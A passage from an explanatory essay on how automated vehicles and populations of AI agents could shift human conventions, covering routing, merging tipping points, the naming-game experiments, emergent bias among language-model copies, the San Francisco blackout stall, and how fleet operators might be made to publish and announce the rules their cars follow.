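Automated cars can also relieve congestion through the routes they take. Suppose 1,000 cars travel to a city each morning. A long road always takes 30 minutes. A short road takes 3 minutes for every 100 cars on it, so if everyone uses it, it takes 30 minutes too. Drivers who care only about their own time will all end up on the short road, since none of them would save time by switching.

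If 200 automated cars take the long road, their passengers still need 30 minutes, but the 800 human drivers on the short road need only 24. The average for all 1,000 cars falls to 25.2 minutes. With 500 automated cars on the long road, the short road takes 15 minutes and the average is 22.5, the lowest possible. In this example, automating a fifth of the cars produces nearly two thirds of the greatest possible saving.

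Sadigh reports simulations in which average delay in the best outcome with altruistic automated cars was a quarter of that in the worst outcome with selfish drivers. Joe-Wong (2023), in *How self-driving cars and human-driven cars could share the road*, writes that such altruism made a difference in simulations when automated cars were 20–50% of the traffic. But people have to agree to ride in those cars. A passenger on the longer road could save several minutes by switching roads, and she knows that the drivers who benefit have given up nothing. Joe-Wong suggests compensating such passengers with toll exemptions or cheaper parking.

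### When is it worth switching to the machines' convention?

Machines can smooth a traffic wave or take another road without people having to learn anything. On the ring, the waves returned after the controlled car went back to normal driving. A convention is more durable because it consists of what people expect of one another, and machines can change it only by changing those expectations.

Where one lane of a road ends, local drivers might merge early, as soon as they see the sign, while automated cars use both lanes to the end and then take turns. Two drivers who follow the same convention get through smoothly, and each gains 1 point if they merge early or v points if they take turns at the end. If their conventions differ, neither gains anything.

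Suppose a share m of the cars a driver meets are automated, and all other people still merge early. She can expect

(1 − m) × 1 points from merging early, and m × v points from merging late.

She does better by switching when m is greater than 1 / (1 + v). If the two conventions are equally good, the machines have to make up more than half of the traffic she meets. If merging late is worth three times as much, anything over a quarter is enough. If it is worth only a third as much, she should switch only when they exceed three quarters. Each person who switches makes switching more attractive to the next, so a city could move quite suddenly from one convention to the other.

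The calculation assumes that the driver cannot tell automated cars from human-driven ones. If she can, she merges early with people and late with machines, and she has no reason to change how she treats people, however common the machines become. Marking automated cars could therefore protect a human convention, but drivers would have to remember two conventions.

### Tipping points among people

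In an experiment, people switched sooner than they would have if they calculated like this. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, published by Damon Centola and three colleagues in 2018, describes a naming game that 194 people played online in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, but every group soon settled on a single name.

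The researchers then added a minority of confederates who always used a different name, even when they lost out by doing so. Minorities below about 25% of the group converted hardly anyone. At about 25% and above, most or all of the others switched to the new name, although it was no better than the old one.

The threshold can be well below half because people judge by recent experience, which varies by chance. Suppose each person uses whichever name she heard more often in her last five encounters. When a quarter of the group always uses the new name, about 10% of the others will happen to have heard it at least three times out of five. They start to use it, so everyone else hears it more often. Repeating the calculation gives these shares for the whole group:

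| Committed minority | Share using the new name at each step |
|---|---|
| 15% | 15%, 17%, 18%, 19%, levelling off at about 20% |
| 25% | 25%, 33%, 40%, 49%, 61%, 78%, 94%, 100% |

With a memory of five, the tipping point is about 17%. Longer memories raise it, because a run of unusual encounters then counts for less.

A fleet of automated cars resembles Centola's confederates because it will keep following its convention, whatever the consequences, until its maker changes the program. But we can't assume that a road custom would also tip at 25%. The players had used their name for only a few minutes, while drivers have years of habit and must consider the law and the risk of injury. Drivers can also often recognise a driverless car, whereas the players couldn't recognise a confederate. Still, a fleet that makes up 1% of a city's traffic may make up far more of it on a few streets, and a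 custom could change there first.

### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) ran the naming game with groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model and no people. Each copy had a memory of only its own last few encounters and was not told that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on shared names, with no central direction.

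Even when a single copy with no history chose between two names about evenly, groups of copies settled on one much more often than the other. Suppose an agent that says Q and fails to match repeats Q 60% of the time, while one that says M and fails to match repeats M 50% of the time and otherwise switches to Q. After a mismatch between the two, the chance that a randomly chosen one of them says Q next is (60% + 50%) / 2 = 55%. Over many rounds, that small bias can lead the group to settle on Q. A developer who tests one agent at a time, with no history, will not see the bias.

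Committed minorities could overturn a convention here too. The share they needed ranged from a few per cent to more than half, depending on the model and on whether the group had settled on the name it tended to favour. The models are now old, so these figures are unlikely to hold for current ones. The findings are still relevant to testing, because software agents that negotiate or book on people's behalf will increasingly deal with one another, and customs could form among them that no developer chose. People who joined in later would have to adapt to those customs.

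### When assistance removes the favour

Machines can also weaken a human norm without introducing a convention of their own. Hirokazu Shirado, Shunichi Kasahara and Nicholas Christakis (2023) tested this with 300 people in *Emergence and Collapse of Reciprocity in Semiautomatic Driving Coordination Experiments*. Pairs of participants drove small robotic vehicles towards each other over the internet, and one had to move aside for the other to get through quickly. This is a game of Chicken, but pairs who play repeatedly can be fair by taking turns to give way.

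People gave way more often when their vehicles had automatic braking. Other vehicles had automatic steering, which swerved to avoid a crash. Pairs with automatic steering never began taking turns, and each driver pursued her own interest. This continued after the researchers switched the steering off. Being able to send messages helped other pairs make mutual concessions, but it did not help these pairs because they rarely sent any.

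Shirado and colleagues suggest that braking supports a person's decision, while steering replaces it. If a car brakes automatically, its driver still has to decide who goes next. If it swerves automatically, she has not chosen to let anyone through, so the other driver has no favour to return. Both systems prevent collisions, so a safety test that counted only crashes would not show this difference.

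The people in these pairs met repeatedly, which drivers in a city seldom do. The loss may matter more among neighbours on a narrow lane, or among workers who share a warehouse with assisted forklifts, than at a busy junction. The result is still the most direct evidence from people that a machine can change how they treat each other, and the machine was a driving aid that many buyers would consider a clear improvement.

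### Machines as examples to copy

Whether helpful machines would make people more helpful over the long run is a question that researchers have so far studied mostly in evolutionary models. These contain no people. Simulated agents play a game, compare results and sometimes copy one another. In the usual version, an agent copies another with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

where d is how much more the other agent earned, and β, the intensity of selection, sets how much earnings matter. If the other earned 1 point more, the probability is 52% when β is 0.1, which is almost a coin toss, and over 99% when β is 5.

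Zimmaro and colleagues found that "Samaritan" machines, which help everyone, produced more cooperation than "Discriminatory" machines, which help only cooperators, unless people were strongly inclined to copy whoever earned more (a large β in the model). In that case, the Discriminatory machines produced more cooperation.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a helper loses 1 point, the partner gains 4, and a share m of partners are machines. If the machines help everyone, a defector always earns 1 point more than a cooperator. If they help only cooperators, a cooperator gets an extra 4m points on average, so cooperators earn more than defectors once machines make up more than a quarter of partners. This difference in earnings strongly affects agents that copy whoever earns most. Agents that copy almost at random are probably influenced more by how much cooperation they see, and machines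 that help everyone always cooperate.

When the simulated agents could tell machines from humans, cooperation was higher if they ignored the machines' earnings. Machines that help everyone presumably earn little, so an agent that looked at their earnings would conclude that helping is unprofitable. Nobody has shown which value of β describes drivers or office workers, so designers cannot yet use the models to decide which machine to build. The models do indicate that the right choice for one population may be wrong for another.

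### Thousands of cars, one policy

A company that wants its machines to influence a convention benefits from having them all behave alike, but machines that behave alike can also all fail together. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

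The cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and the cars waited in the road.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each of which needs a minute of help once every five hours. That makes about 3 requests a minute, and ten remote workers can handle 10. If a power cut makes each car ask for help every ten minutes, the workers receive 100 requests a minute and can still answer only 10. A fleet staffed on the assumption that cars get into difficulty independently can therefore meet its target for years, then come to a standstill the first time a single event affects many cars at once.

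Human drivers also handle dark signals badly, but some wait too long while others push through, so traffic at the junction keeps moving, though not smoothly. The Nashville test had a smaller failure of the same kind as Waymo's. On the Thursday, the central server that sent out target speeds responded slowly or not at all, which affected more than 80 cars at once. Hayat and colleagues had designed their controller to keep working using only its own car's measurements if the connection failed. A fallback like that limits the damage without changing how the cars drive in normal conditions.

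Having several manufacturers would help too, provided that they did not all buy the same software or rely on the same network, but people would have to learn how each manufacturer's cars behave. Uniformity helps after a failure, because a company can correct all its cars within days, which is impossible with a city's human drivers. Waymo, for example, said that it would update its whole fleet to take account of regional power cuts and proceed more decisively at traffic lights that have lost power.

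### Preserving bad customs, and changing them

A fleet that copies today's customs also acts as a committed minority, favouring whatever people already do. In the example of the lane that ends, suppose that both conventions work equally well for a driver who follows the same one as the others. Without machines, a driver benefits from switching to the new convention once more than half of the others have switched. If 30% of the cars are machines that copy the old convention, more than half of all cars must still switch, but only people can, so more than 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, of them must do so.

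Machines that copy human customs can preserve bad ones. British drivers seem largely to ignore rule H2 of the Highway Code, which gives pedestrians priority at junctions. A self-driving car trained on recordings of those drivers would ignore it too, and would keep doing so after some of them had begun to follow it. Retraining on newer recordings would not solve the problem, because they would include the self-driving cars' own driving and so make the old custom look more common among people than it was.

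A fleet that obeyed H2 would have the opposite effect. Pedestrians would find that some cars gave way, and drivers behind those cars would have to wait too. Here the company would not have to decide which custom is better, because public authorities have already published a rule. But a car that stops unexpectedly may surprise the driver behind, so the fleet's cars would need to slow down early while the custom was changing.

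Companies have much less right to choose where no public rule exists and one group's gain is another's loss. One example is whether cars or pedestrians should wait on a narrow street. A fleet operator sells journeys by car, so it has an interest in the answer. It could also change the custom without anyone deciding to, by programming its cars to give way a little less each year, and pedestrians would notice only that drivers no longer stopped for them.

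Sweden changed a convention publicly when the whole country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Voters had rejected the change by a large majority in a 1955 referendum, but parliament approved it in 1963, and the government spent the next four years preparing roads, vehicles and drivers. The many people who disagreed with the decision knew who had made it, when it would take effect and whom they could vote out.

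Customs about merging or giving way don't need an act of parliament. A city could require operators to publish the rules their cars follow when they meet people, announce changes in advance, and try them in one district first while somebody independent measures the effect on pedestrians and other drivers. Operators would object that this slows down improvements and reveals their methods to competitors. An exception for urgent safety repairs would answer part of the first objection. As for the second, a rule about who goes first is hard to keep secret because it works only if the people in the street know it.
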